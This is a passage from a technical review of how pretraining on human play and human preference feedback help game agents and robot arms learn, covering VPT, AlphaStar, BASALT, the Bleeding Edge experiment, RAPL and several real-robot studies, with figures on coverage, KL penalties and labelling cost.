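| Pretrained, then cloned early-game video | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Pretrained, then cloned early-game video | No | 4 at most | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

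The best policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The early-game video was a subset of about 3,000 hours, taken from the first five minutes of videos in which a player starts a new world. Copying it made the policy do more of what it could already do, such as making 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but added no new behaviour. Even so, the reward from reinforcement learning rose from about 13 to 25. Baker and colleagues suspect that the first pretrained policy was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. Similarly, in the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, supervised training made a rare behaviour occur often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

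Contractors also recorded about 420 hours of house building, and a policy trained to copy these recordings was the most skilled before reinforcement learning. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the pretrained policy and went on to make stone tools. In preliminary runs, it improved faster at first with reinforcement learning, but the early-game policy overtook it and was more likely to smelt iron.

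Although the reward gave partial credit, the randomly initialized policy failed because even the first reward was out of its reach. The simulator supplied both the episodes and the reward, so a shortage of labels or misled raters cannot explain the failure. The game's difficulty alone cannot explain it either, because the pretrained policies played the same game with the same controls.

Human raters could have given finer credit than this reward did, for example by preferring a clip where the player turns towards a tree or holds the attack button for longer. The VPT experiment did not test this, so it does not show that comparisons would have failed from a random start. Pretraining gave the policy both better visual features and better coverage, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

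### What the KL penalty protected

Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The policy obtained only the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones. While the policy was learning to chop logs reliably, it received no reward for knowing how to make a pickaxe, and it had probably lost that skill by the time it had enough wood to use it.

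VPT used the penalty ρ × KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the reference policy, π is the policy being trained, and ρ sets the penalty's weight. This penalty is large when the trained policy stops doing things that the reference policy often does, so it is well suited to preserving unused skills. RLHF normally uses the reverse order, KL(π ‖ π₀), which mainly discourages new behaviour. VPT reduced ρ slightly after each of about 4,000 updates, ending at about 14% of its initial value, so that the policy could eventually move away from human play.

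Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on language models did little except stop the policy from moving as far. The contrast with Minecraft probably comes from when each skill is rewarded. A Minecraft policy has to keep a skill such as smelting for thousands of episodes before it receives any reward for it. The penalty therefore mainly preserved coverage in Minecraft, where there was no faulty reward model to guard against.

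The size of the effect is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. The run without the penalty also used a lower learning rate, the best of five tried, because at the usual rate the policy did not even learn to collect logs. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore have come from making training more stable. Instead of the penalty, the run that started from random weights used a bonus for varied actions, a common way to encourage exploration.

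### Human games in StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows the same pattern with a different reward. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) measured how much each use of human games contributed. They report the results as Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses.

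| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| Same, with a KL penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

A bot that never acts scores zero on this scale and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418, so the agent that learned without human games was worse than the weakest opponent in the game. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy added only 84 points to that policy's score. The penalty added another 380, which corresponds to winning about 90% of games against the version without it.

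To explain why exploration fails, Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Any clumsy attempt to use aircraft makes it lose more often, so it abandons aircraft before learning to use them well. These tests used one map, one pairing of the game's three factions and a limited amount of training. The full AlphaStar, trained for 44 days, ranked above 99.8% of human players.

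### Minecraft tasks judged by people

The BASALT competitions, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conferences in 2021 and 2022, used human judgement to evaluate Minecraft agents. Entrants built agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals in a village, and building a house in the village's style. The tasks had no reward function. The organizers supplied recordings of people doing them, and judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better. A rating system turned these choices into scores.

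*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the leading teams used human feedback when the organizers retrained their agents, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it. The winning team, KAIROS, combined hand-written rules with an image classifier and a navigation policy cloned from recordings of human play.

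The third-placed team, NotYourRL, followed the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human comparisons. Instead, it used automatic rules that always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted over 80% of these rankings in every task, yet training the agent on it brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted the version that had only imitated people. A reward model can probably predict such rankings by recognising human play in general, without learning what a finished waterfall looks like.

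In 2022 entrants could start from the VPT policy, and the organizers released over 600 hours of recordings. This is close to how language models are trained. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the judges' scores, averaged here over the four tasks.

| Entrant | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | Ordinary play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
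| GoUp, first place | Hand-written scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned VPT policy | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Organizers' baseline | VPT fine-tuned by behaviour cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward model trained on human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation plus a reward model trained on human preferences | −0.38 |
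| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The two teams that used preference learning did no better than plain imitation, and the differences are too small to mean much. KAIROS, which had won the year before with hand-written rules, came ninth. These results count against a simple version of the coverage explanation.

However, this was a weak test. The organizers allowed each team four days on one old GPU for all four tasks, while the VPT runs took six days on 80 GPUs. KABasalt spent much of its effort getting the VPT models to work with existing reinforcement learning software. KAIROS penalized changes between successive versions of its policy, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it drifts from VPT.

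The prior may also have covered too little. Milani and colleagues note that every entrant's agent could now walk around the world, and that the agents differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. GoUp overcame the difficulty with placing blocks by using scripts to build pillars, walls and doors. It scored 1.11 on house-building, against −0.36 for KAIROS and at least 2.28 for the human players.

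Judges declared fewer draws when the starting policy was better, which is some evidence that the better policy made comparisons more informative. Judges called 80% of pairs a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The 2022 share was highest for the pen and the house, which require the most building. The organizers also used a different pool of judges in 2022, so the starting policy may not be the only reason for the drop.

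### Generalist agents since 2025

More recent game agents learn from far more varied play, but few projects compare them with policies trained from scratch. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *NitroGen*. They trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, extracting the actions from controller inputs shown on screen. They then left one game out of pretraining and trained two policies on it, one pretrained and one starting from scratch, with the same architecture, recordings and computation.

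Pretraining raised the task-completion rate by an average of 10% in relative terms in a maze-like adventure game seen from above, and by 25% in a 3D action game. In the action game, with 30 hours of recordings, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks that depended on rules specific to that game.

These gains are much smaller than the gap between VPT's starting points, probably because both of NitroGen's policies learned from recordings of the new game. Even the policy that started from scratch had demonstrations covering useful behavior, whereas VPT's randomly initialized policy had to find everything by trial and error. Broad pretraining seems to matter most when nobody has demonstrated the task, and it helps less with skills specific to one game.

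Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together can add a lot to a pretrained game agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an agent for the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail that was pretrained on about 2,400 hours of play. On two quests it had not trained on, its success rate at verified milestones was 34.4% and 47.9%. These rates rose to 80.0% and 83.6% after instruction tuning on about 1,000 hours of annotated play, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards checked by the game. The figures do not separate the effects of the two later stages, and they include no agent trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025), which presents a game agent from ByteDance, reports about twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, but this also compares only pretrained systems.

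DreamerV3 has collected diamonds in Minecraft from a random start, without any human data. The algorithm learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on those predictions. Its controls were simpler than VPT's, and blocks broke faster, which removed much of the difficulty of holding down one button for three seconds. The value of pretraining on human play therefore depends partly on the controls that researchers choose.

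None of these newer projects trained its agent on human comparisons, as the researchers behind an agent for the console game Bleeding Edge did.

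## A console-game agent trained through the language-model pipeline

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for Bleeding Edge, a 2020 Xbox game in which two teams of four fight each other. They used the same stages as InstructGPT, pretraining the policy on human behaviour, fine-tuning it on good examples, fitting a reward model to comparisons between pairs of attempts, and finishing with reinforcement learning. A fixed rule, not a person, chose the better attempt in each pair, so the experiment shows how comparisons affect a pretrained game policy but not how well people can make them.

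### Crossing the island

At the start of a match, a player appears at one of four points on a small island and has to reach one of three jump pads that each throw the player to a different part of the main island. A good player gets there in about ten seconds. Jelley and colleagues wanted a policy that always used one chosen pad. The policy receives the player's view as a small image ten times a second and sets 12 buttons and two joysticks. It has no map or coordinates, and its memory covers only about the last three seconds.

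Pretraining used behaviour cloning to train a 103-million-parameter network on 9,875 hours of recorded human play from 8,788 matches. In 1,000 test episodes, the pretrained policy reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as human players do. Random exploration never reached a pad. The 56% probably understates what the policy had learned, because the recordings covered all thirteen of the game's characters while the test used only one, Ninja. Each test episode also started with an empty memory, which was rare in the recordings.

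Jelley and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on 300 successful Ninja recordings, 100 for each pad. The fine-tuned policy reached a pad in 89% of episodes and went to each of the three fairly evenly. To measure what pretraining contributed, they trained the same network on the 300 recordings alone. This network failed about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the pretrained policy. It reached the left pad in fewer than 10% of episodes, compared with more than 30% for the pretrained policy, although a third of its training recordings went there.

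The pretrained policy could also recover from mistakes. Sometimes it missed a pad, hit the wall behind the pad, turned round and tried again. None of the 300 recordings contained such a recovery, and the policy without pretraining kept running into the wall. This is anecdotal, from watching the policies play, but it fits the failure rates.

Before any preference comparisons, the policy behaved as wanted in roughly three episodes out of ten. This is excellent coverage compared with the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, where a rate of 3.5% was enough.

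### A reward model with the policy's own features

Jelley and colleagues let the fine-tuned policy play 2,400 episodes and set aside 1,400 of them for testing. Their rule ranked episodes that reached the chosen pad above those that reached another pad, and both above failures. Among episodes with the same outcome, it ranked shorter ones higher. Applying the rule to every possible pair of the 1,000 training episodes gave about 500,000 comparisons, and about 15 episodes are enough for 100.

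The reward model took its features from the fine-tuned policy. For each moment of an attempt, the policy's frozen transformer produced 1,024 numbers, and a small network learned to turn these into one score for the whole attempt. A second reward model, used as a control, took its features from a random, untrained projection of each image.

With the policy's features, about 100 comparisons gave over 90% accuracy on the test attempts. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many in under an hour. The random features did worse at every number of comparisons, and their results varied a lot between runs.

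With the right pad as the target, more comparisons made the reward model with random features worse, until it agreed with the rule on only about 20% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The likely cause is an accidental imbalance in the data, in which 84% of the attempts that reached the right pad began at the same point, in the bottom left of the island. Jelley and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to prefer short attempts from that point, whichever pad they reached, which would be a case of reward misidentification. The reward model with the policy's features was trained on the same data but reached about 100% accuracy with the full set.

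The Bleeding Edge results support the feature part of the pretraining explanation better than the Atari experiments did. In the Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues found that copying a policy's weights into the reward model destabilized training. The Bleeding Edge features came from a policy that had finished imitation learning and stayed fixed afterwards, which may explain the difference. Robotics researchers also reuse pretrained features for rewards, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes a method that uses its human feedback to adapt a pretrained vision encoder.

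The control was weak, though. Its features were untrained, had half as many dimensions, and carried no memory of earlier frames. The experiment therefore shows that the policy's features beat arbitrary ones, but not that they beat features learned from photographs or an image network trained directly on the comparisons. It also cannot separate the contribution of the 9,875 hours from that of the 300 recordings, because the policy had learned from both.

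### Training towards the left pad

The last stage ran for 9,600 episodes, or about a day of play. After each episode, the reward model gave the attempt a single score, as reward models do for a language model's reply. A simple algorithm called REINFORCE then raised the probability of the actions taken in proportion to that score.

With the left pad as the target, every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, was good enough to get the policy to reach the pad consistently. Reward models trained on more comparisons generally did better. Most runs needed nearly the whole day.

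Jelley and colleagues therefore added a step before reinforcement learning. They scored the training attempts with the reward model, kept the top 20%, and trained the policy to copy them. They call this step "preference fine-tuning", but "selective cloning" avoids confusion with the term's wider sense. The step improved results with every reward model.

They also tried a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned policy and found it unnecessary. They explain that reinforcement learning changed only the small network after the transformer, so with the rest frozen, the policy could not move very far. VPT, by contrast, lost its skills in Minecraft without a penalty, and the difference probably also has to do with the length of the task. Crossing the island takes ten seconds and earns a reward at the end, so an unrewarded skill has little time to fade.

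### Why the right pad was harder

Reaching the right pad looks like the mirror image of reaching the left one, and the fine-tuned policy reached both about equally often. Without selective cloning, however, the policy reached the right pad only about 40% of the time after a day of training.

The researchers found the reason by plotting the fine-tuned policy's paths. Its runs to the left pad came fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad came from the two starting points on the right, where half of all episodes begin.

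If the policy reached the right pad in 30% of all episodes before reinforcement learning, its success rate was about 59% from the left-hand starts and 0.6% from the right-hand ones. If the right-hand rate had stayed constant, the 4,800 episodes that began on the right would have included about 29 successes, or one success every 20 updates. A policy that always reached the pad from the left-hand starts and never from the right-hand ones would score 50%, not far above the 40% that the trained policy reached.

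This is the paper's most informative result because it is close to a controlled test of coverage. The two kinds of start shared the same network, the same reward model and perfectly consistent labels, and differed mainly in how often the policy already did the right thing. The result also shows that an average can mislead, since the policy succeeded in 30% of all episodes but in under 1% of those from half of the starting situations. Reinforcement learning needs successes in each situation, much as a language model needs some good answers to each kind of prompt.

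Supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused the imbalance. When Jelley and colleagues skipped it and trained the original pretrained policy against the same reward models, the results for the left and right pads were much more alike, but training was slower and ended at a lower success rate. Fine-tuning on the 300 recordings had made the policy more reliable and its routes less varied. Yue and colleagues found something similar when they trained language models on mathematics problems.

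With selective cloning, the policy learned to reach the right pad almost every time within the same budget. It isn't obvious why, since nearly all the attempts it copied must also have begun on the left. Perhaps the pretrained network could learn to head for that pad from one side of the island and generalize to the other.

Pretraining didn't help in every comparison. Jelley and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on policies trained only on the 300 recordings. The pretrained policy did clearly better than one of the same size without pretraining when the target was the left pad, but worse when it was the right pad, because its routes to that pad were so lopsided. These runs varied a lot, so the second result may not be reliable, but it fits the idea that pretraining helps only when it leaves the policy with some chance of showing the wanted behaviour.

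### What the experiment leaves open

A rule made the labels, so comparisons took no human work and no camera angle could fool the rater. Two of the three rival explanations therefore could not apply. The third is that control is a harder kind of problem. Preference fine-tuning worked about as it does on a language model, even though the agent worked from camera images, had only a partial view and made a hundred decisions per attempt. This counts somewhat against the third explanation, but the task was short, the island was nearly the same each time, and one score per attempt was enough. A match of Bleeding Edge, with opponents who react, would be a much harder test.

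The experiment also doesn't show that comparisons were needed. A game that can report which pad a player reached can reward the right one directly, but no run in the paper used such a reward. No run started from random weights either. A random policy never reached a pad, and it could not have learned from comparisons under this rule, because every failed attempt runs until it times out and the rule can't rank one failure above another. A person could say which of two failures got closer to the pad.

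The amount of human work the procedure would take is also uncertain. A person would not need to make all 500,000 comparisons, since sorting the same 1,000 attempts would take at most about 9,000. At 20 seconds of video per comparison, that is 50 hours. Jelley and colleagues suggest having people rank several attempts at once, as OpenAI's contractors did. They calculate that ranking five at a time is four times as efficient as judging single pairs, which is a bit generous because some of the comparisons in a ranking follow from the others.

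Episodes were also slow because a modern console game usually has to run in real time to draw its images. In this respect, Bleeding Edge is closer to a physical robot than to Atari. A day was enough because the policy could already cross the island.

### People as raters in games

No later project seems to have repeated the Bleeding Edge procedure with human raters. In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues revised their work into a position paper that argues researchers should train game agents the way they train language models and presents the experiment as a proof of concept.

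The closest comparable study with human raters is older and much larger. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained agents to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated playroom, for example to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The agents first learned by behaviour cloning from recordings of people playing together. Raters then watched recorded five-minute sessions and marked moments where the player made progress or went backwards. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, about 30,000 hours of play.

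The team had raters mark moments within a session instead of comparing sessions, because free-form sessions with different rooms and requests are hard to compare. Its reward model therefore compares two moments of the same session. If a rater put a positive mark between them, the later moment counts as preferred, and the Bradley-Terry model is applied to that preference. The reward for each step is the rise in the model's score during that step, so the rewards over a session add up to its total progress. The agent therefore gets credit for partial progress based on human judgment, which the Bleeding Edge rule could not provide.

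As in Bleeding Edge, the reward model started from the cloned agent's weights. On a test of placing one object next to another, behaviour cloning stopped improving the success rate after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. People who gave instructions judged the final agent successful about 92% as often as they judged human players successful. Agents trained on hand-coded rewards did well on the hand-coded tests but struggled when interacting with people. Every agent in the project used imitation learning, so the results support adding human feedback to a prior but don't measure how much the prior contributed.

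Smaller recent studies suggest that human labels for games can be very noisy. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 people on a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Most participants gave feedback with no clear relation to what the agent was doing, and they rated nearly identical moments very differently. Noise doesn't always prevent learning. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true scores, but the paper's method still learned significantly faster in both tasks tested. The paper also cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

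People may also want something other than what a rule measures. In some comparisons in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study with five volunteers, most chose the clip with the lower true score, even though the screen showed both scores, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A game designer who cares about style might also disagree with the Bleeding Edge rule, which always favored the faster of two runs to the same pad.

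## Real robot arms: what a human comparison costs

In the Bleeding Edge experiment, a rule ranked the attempts and the game ran unattended for a day. A physical arm needs people throughout, so the explanation based on labelling work is strongest for real robots.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* argues that RLHF has not worked as well for robots as for language models because a reward model that works from camera images needs an impractical amount of human feedback. In its hardware experiments, collecting 200 preference rankings for one task took about a day.

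### Two and a half minutes per ranking

If that day was eight hours long, each ranking took 2.4 minutes. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds to compare two simulated clips, so a ranking on the real arm took roughly 30 to 50 times as long. At the real arm's rate, the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot would take three and a half working days, and the 5,500 for each Atari game would take more than five weeks. The 198,000 or more comparisons used for InstructGPT would take one person about four years.

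The paper does not break down how the day was spent, but judging is very unlikely to account for most of it. The robot has to make each attempt, someone has to rearrange the objects for the next one, and the user has to watch the videos. People rank three videos at a time. If every ranking used three new attempts, 2.4 minutes per ranking would leave 48 seconds for each attempt, including the movement, the reset and the viewing, which is plausible for picking up a cup.

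Reusing recorded attempts makes rankings quicker to collect but less informative. Twelve recordings contain 220 different sets of three, so ranking every set would give more than the 200 rankings that took a day to collect. But all 220 rankings follow once a user has sorted the twelve recordings from best to worst, which takes about 30 pairwise choices. Different attempts are therefore scarcer on hardware than human opinions about them.

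### Using the labels to teach the robot what to look at

An ordinary reward model has to learn two things from comparisons, which parts of the image matter and how much they are worth. The method in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, called RAPL, uses the comparisons only for the former. It starts with a vision encoder, a network already trained on a large set of images, which turns each camera image into a short list of numbers. The rankings then adjust the encoder so that videos the user values similarly get similar numbers. For an anchor video i and two others, j and k, RAPL uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

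P(user finds j closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))),

where d is the distance between two videos. RAPL calculates this distance by optimal transport, a method for finding the least costly way to turn one collection into another. It matches the frames of one video to the frames of the other, and a match costs more when the encoder's numbers for the two frames differ more.

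After that, the reward needs no further training. RAPL compares the robot's attempt with a video of an attempt that the user liked, and the robot's frame at time t earns

r(t) = −(sum over frames s of the liked video) c(t, s) × m(t, s),

where c(t, s) is the difference between the two frames and m(t, s) is how much of frame t the best matching assigns to frame s. The robot therefore earns more at each moment when the scene looks like part of a good attempt, in the respects the user cares about.

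In simulation, a program supplied the rankings in place of a user, and a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together. With 150 rankings, RAPL produced a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time, similar to one trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it still reached about 45%. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model on the same 150 rankings succeeded about 10% of the time at most, and doubling the rankings helped only slightly. Heat maps showed that this reward model focused on the robot's arm and the background, a case of reward misidentification. RAPL's reward also used ten expert videos, so the rankings were not its only information about the task.

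Pretrained encoders not adjusted with rankings did as badly as the ordinary reward model, even with the same optimal-transport reward. These included encoders trained on photographs and on first-person video of human activities. In Bleeding Edge, features from a policy that had imitated human players needed only about 100 comparisons to be useful. General visual pretraining seems to give weaker features than pretraining on the behaviour itself, although a few dozen labels can make up much of the difference.

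In the three hardware tasks, the user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, pick up a bag of chips by its edge, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations showing several ways to do it. The user then ranked 20 sets of the policy's own attempts. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to generate 200 synthetic rankings, and DPO, which the next section covers, trained the policy on the synthetic ones. The table gives the share of 15 test attempts that the user judged good.

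| Source of the rankings for DPO | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The user, directly | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL and the 100 direct rankings both average 0.67 over the three tasks. At 2.4 minutes each, 20 rankings take 48 minutes and 100 take four hours. Each score comes from only 15 attempts, so a gap of 0.1 is one or two attempts, and the ordering within a single task is unreliable.

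This is good evidence for the labelling-work explanation, because the starting policy stayed the same and better use of a few labels more than doubled its score. But that policy already did what the user wanted in 20% to 40% of attempts, because the demonstrations included the preferred way of grasping. Fine-tuning had to select among grasps the policy could already perform, much as it does with a language model.

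### Several judgements from one viewing

Collecting more labels may not help if each label is unclear. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that one overall judgement is often ambiguous on long tasks. In one of their tasks, a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate. Suppose it picks up the toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and uses the spatula but drops the toast in the other. Raters may reasonably disagree about which attempt is better, and a reward model can't infer from their choice which fault they minded. Short clips are also hard to compare, because one may show the start of the task and the other the end.

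In Freeform Preference Learning, a rater watches two whole attempts side by side, names the criteria that matter in ordinary words, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and picks a winner on each. On the toast task, 295 pairs produced 1,477 judgements, about five per pair. Raters used 41 names for their criteria, which fell into six topics. On the other three real-world tasks, raters used criteria fixed in advance, so only the toast task shows how raters choose their own.

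Asking several questions about each pair of videos took about half as much time per label, because the rater watches the videos only once. The speed-up was 1.85 times, so a pair with five answers still took about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. The method also produces more labels from each robot attempt. The toast comparisons used 148 demonstrations and 128 attempts by the policy, and raters judged each of these attempts on several criteria.

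The reward model is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that takes a video and the name of a criterion as input. It scores each moment of the video and adds up the scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to each judgement separately. Because the criterion is ordinary text, the model benefits from language pretraining and can, for example, treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same criterion.

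### Why not PPO?

Christiano and colleagues and OpenAI's InstructGPT team trained their policies with on-policy reinforcement learning, which learns from the current policy's attempts and needs new ones after almost every update. This is practical in a simulator or with a language model. But Torne and colleagues consider PPO, an on-policy method, too wasteful for a physical arm, where earlier attempts are too valuable to throw away.

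They instead train the policy by supervised learning on every recorded attempt, good or bad, with the attempt's scores written into the instruction. For example, "put the toast in the plate" might be followed by scores for qualities such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. The policy learns what kind of movement goes with which scores, and at test time the operator asks for high scores. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, and the data for the three longer tasks included 100 to 148 demonstrations each.

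The table shows success rates over 20 attempts per task.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Also imitating successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall judgement, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| One overall judgement, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
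| Judgements on several criteria | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Freeform Preference Learning beat the next best method, which used no comparisons, by 38 percentage points. The fourth row is the most relevant to the labelling-work explanation. For the toast task, raters gave 1,492 overall judgements instead of 295, but success rose only from 0 to 2 attempts in 20. The average across the four tasks rose from 0.33 to 0.34. A shortage of labels therefore cannot have been the main obstacle for overall judgements.

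The cube task exaggerates the gap. Its criteria included one for each of the three bowls, so the operator could ask for a particular bowl, which is impossible with a single overall score. Without this task, the gap is still large, with averages of 0.73 for several criteria and 0.40 for the next best method.

Torne and colleagues also ran simulated tasks with small networks that had no pretraining and read object positions instead of images. In one, the robot had to place two objects in the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. The 300 demonstrations contained few complete successes, and a policy trained to imitate them succeeded 4% of the time. Comparing only 70 pairs raised this to 73% when each pair was judged overall and 84% when it was judged on several criteria. A policy that rarely succeeded improved a great deal without broad pretraining, although the demonstrations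 did include a few perfect attempts that comparisons could pick out.

In another simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow ways of putting a nut on a left-hand peg, but only slow ways of putting it on the right-hand one. When the operator asked for the right-hand peg and high speed, the policy placed the nut faster than any right-hand demonstration had. So a policy can sometimes combine abilities that were demonstrated only separately, which makes the coverage requirement less strict than the closed form suggests.

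### Success labels and corrections

Physical Intelligence has had strong results on real robots without human comparisons. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Its pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, plus images and text from the web. For each task, the model first learned from demonstrations of that task, then made its own attempts.

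A person labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator could take over the arms remotely to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learned from the labels to predict how much longer the robot would need to finish, with a large penalty for failure. The training procedure then calculated the advantage of each action,

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + (predicted value after them) − (predicted value now),

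where each step before success earns −1. A positive advantage means that the next second or so went better than the value function expected. The policy received the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input, according to whether the advantage passed a threshold, and learned to produce the recorded action. At run time, its input always contains the positive label. Every correction by an operator counted as positive.

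This method closely resembles the one used by Torne and colleagues, but it uses a single yes-or-no signal instead of several scores. It also reweights the reference policy, by a factor that grows with the chance that an action is an improvement, so it cannot add actions that the policy would never take. Operator corrections avoid this limit because they add the missing behaviour to the training data, which a comparison of two failed attempts cannot do.

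The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as it did before practising, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. One test used only success labels, without corrections. The researchers started each T-shirt in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

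Amin and colleagues also tried PPO on the data they had collected for their own method. PPO compares an action's probability before and after an update, but that probability is hard to compute for a flow policy like theirs. They used an approximation and allowed only small updates to keep training stable, and PPO did far worse than their own method. The data came from earlier policies, so the experiment didn't test PPO with fresh attempts, which a real robot can't supply quickly.

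Success labels still leave the main work of running the robots and resetting the scene. To practise folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 600 attempts in two rounds, spread over four stations. At the 200 seconds allowed in tests, these would have taken 33 hours of robot time. Box assembly took 1,920 attempts, or up to 320 hours at 600 seconds each. A person can quickly judge whether a box is finished, but somebody still has to supply flat cardboard and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues list labelling, corrections and resets as the human work their system still needs.

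They also say that their method explores very little, which is reasonable only when the starting policy already behaves sensibly. Torne and colleagues tested a much weaker starting policy in simulation. In the two-object task, where imitation succeeded 4% of the time, their version of advantage conditioning reached only 17%, against at least 73% with comparisons. A rater can judge which of two failures was better, but a success label doesn't record this. The test used a small network trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence of how a model with Physical Intelligence's pretraining would do.

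*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the approach to humanoid robots for shops, using a different model, GR00T. Like Physical Intelligence, its researchers start each round of training from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the previous round. Amin and colleagues found that this practice helped prevent drift.

### Scoring a peeled potato

Some tasks have no clear point at which they succeed. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught an arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. An operator first recorded 50 to 200 strokes for each, and a diffusion policy learned to imitate them from camera images and a force sensor. One expert then scored the recordings, putting the thickness of the peel into one of six categories twice a second and giving each whole stroke a mark from 0 to 9. A reward model learned to predict the combined score from the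 policy's features, and it ranked over 90% of new pairs in the same order as the expert.

Scoring recorded demonstrations takes fewer resources than any other kind of feedback in the hardware studies because it needs no extra robot time. Fine-tuning then froze the first policy and trained a small network to add a correction to each of its movements, giving more weight to movements that had scored highly. The table gives the success rate and the average mark over five trials.

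| Policy | Apples, success | Apples, mark | Potatoes, success | Potatoes, mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of score | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuned on whole-stroke marks only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Trained from scratch with score weighting | 0% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.0 |

As with toast, one overall verdict was not enough, and on apples it made the policy much worse. Each figure comes from five trials, so the confidence intervals are very wide. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%.

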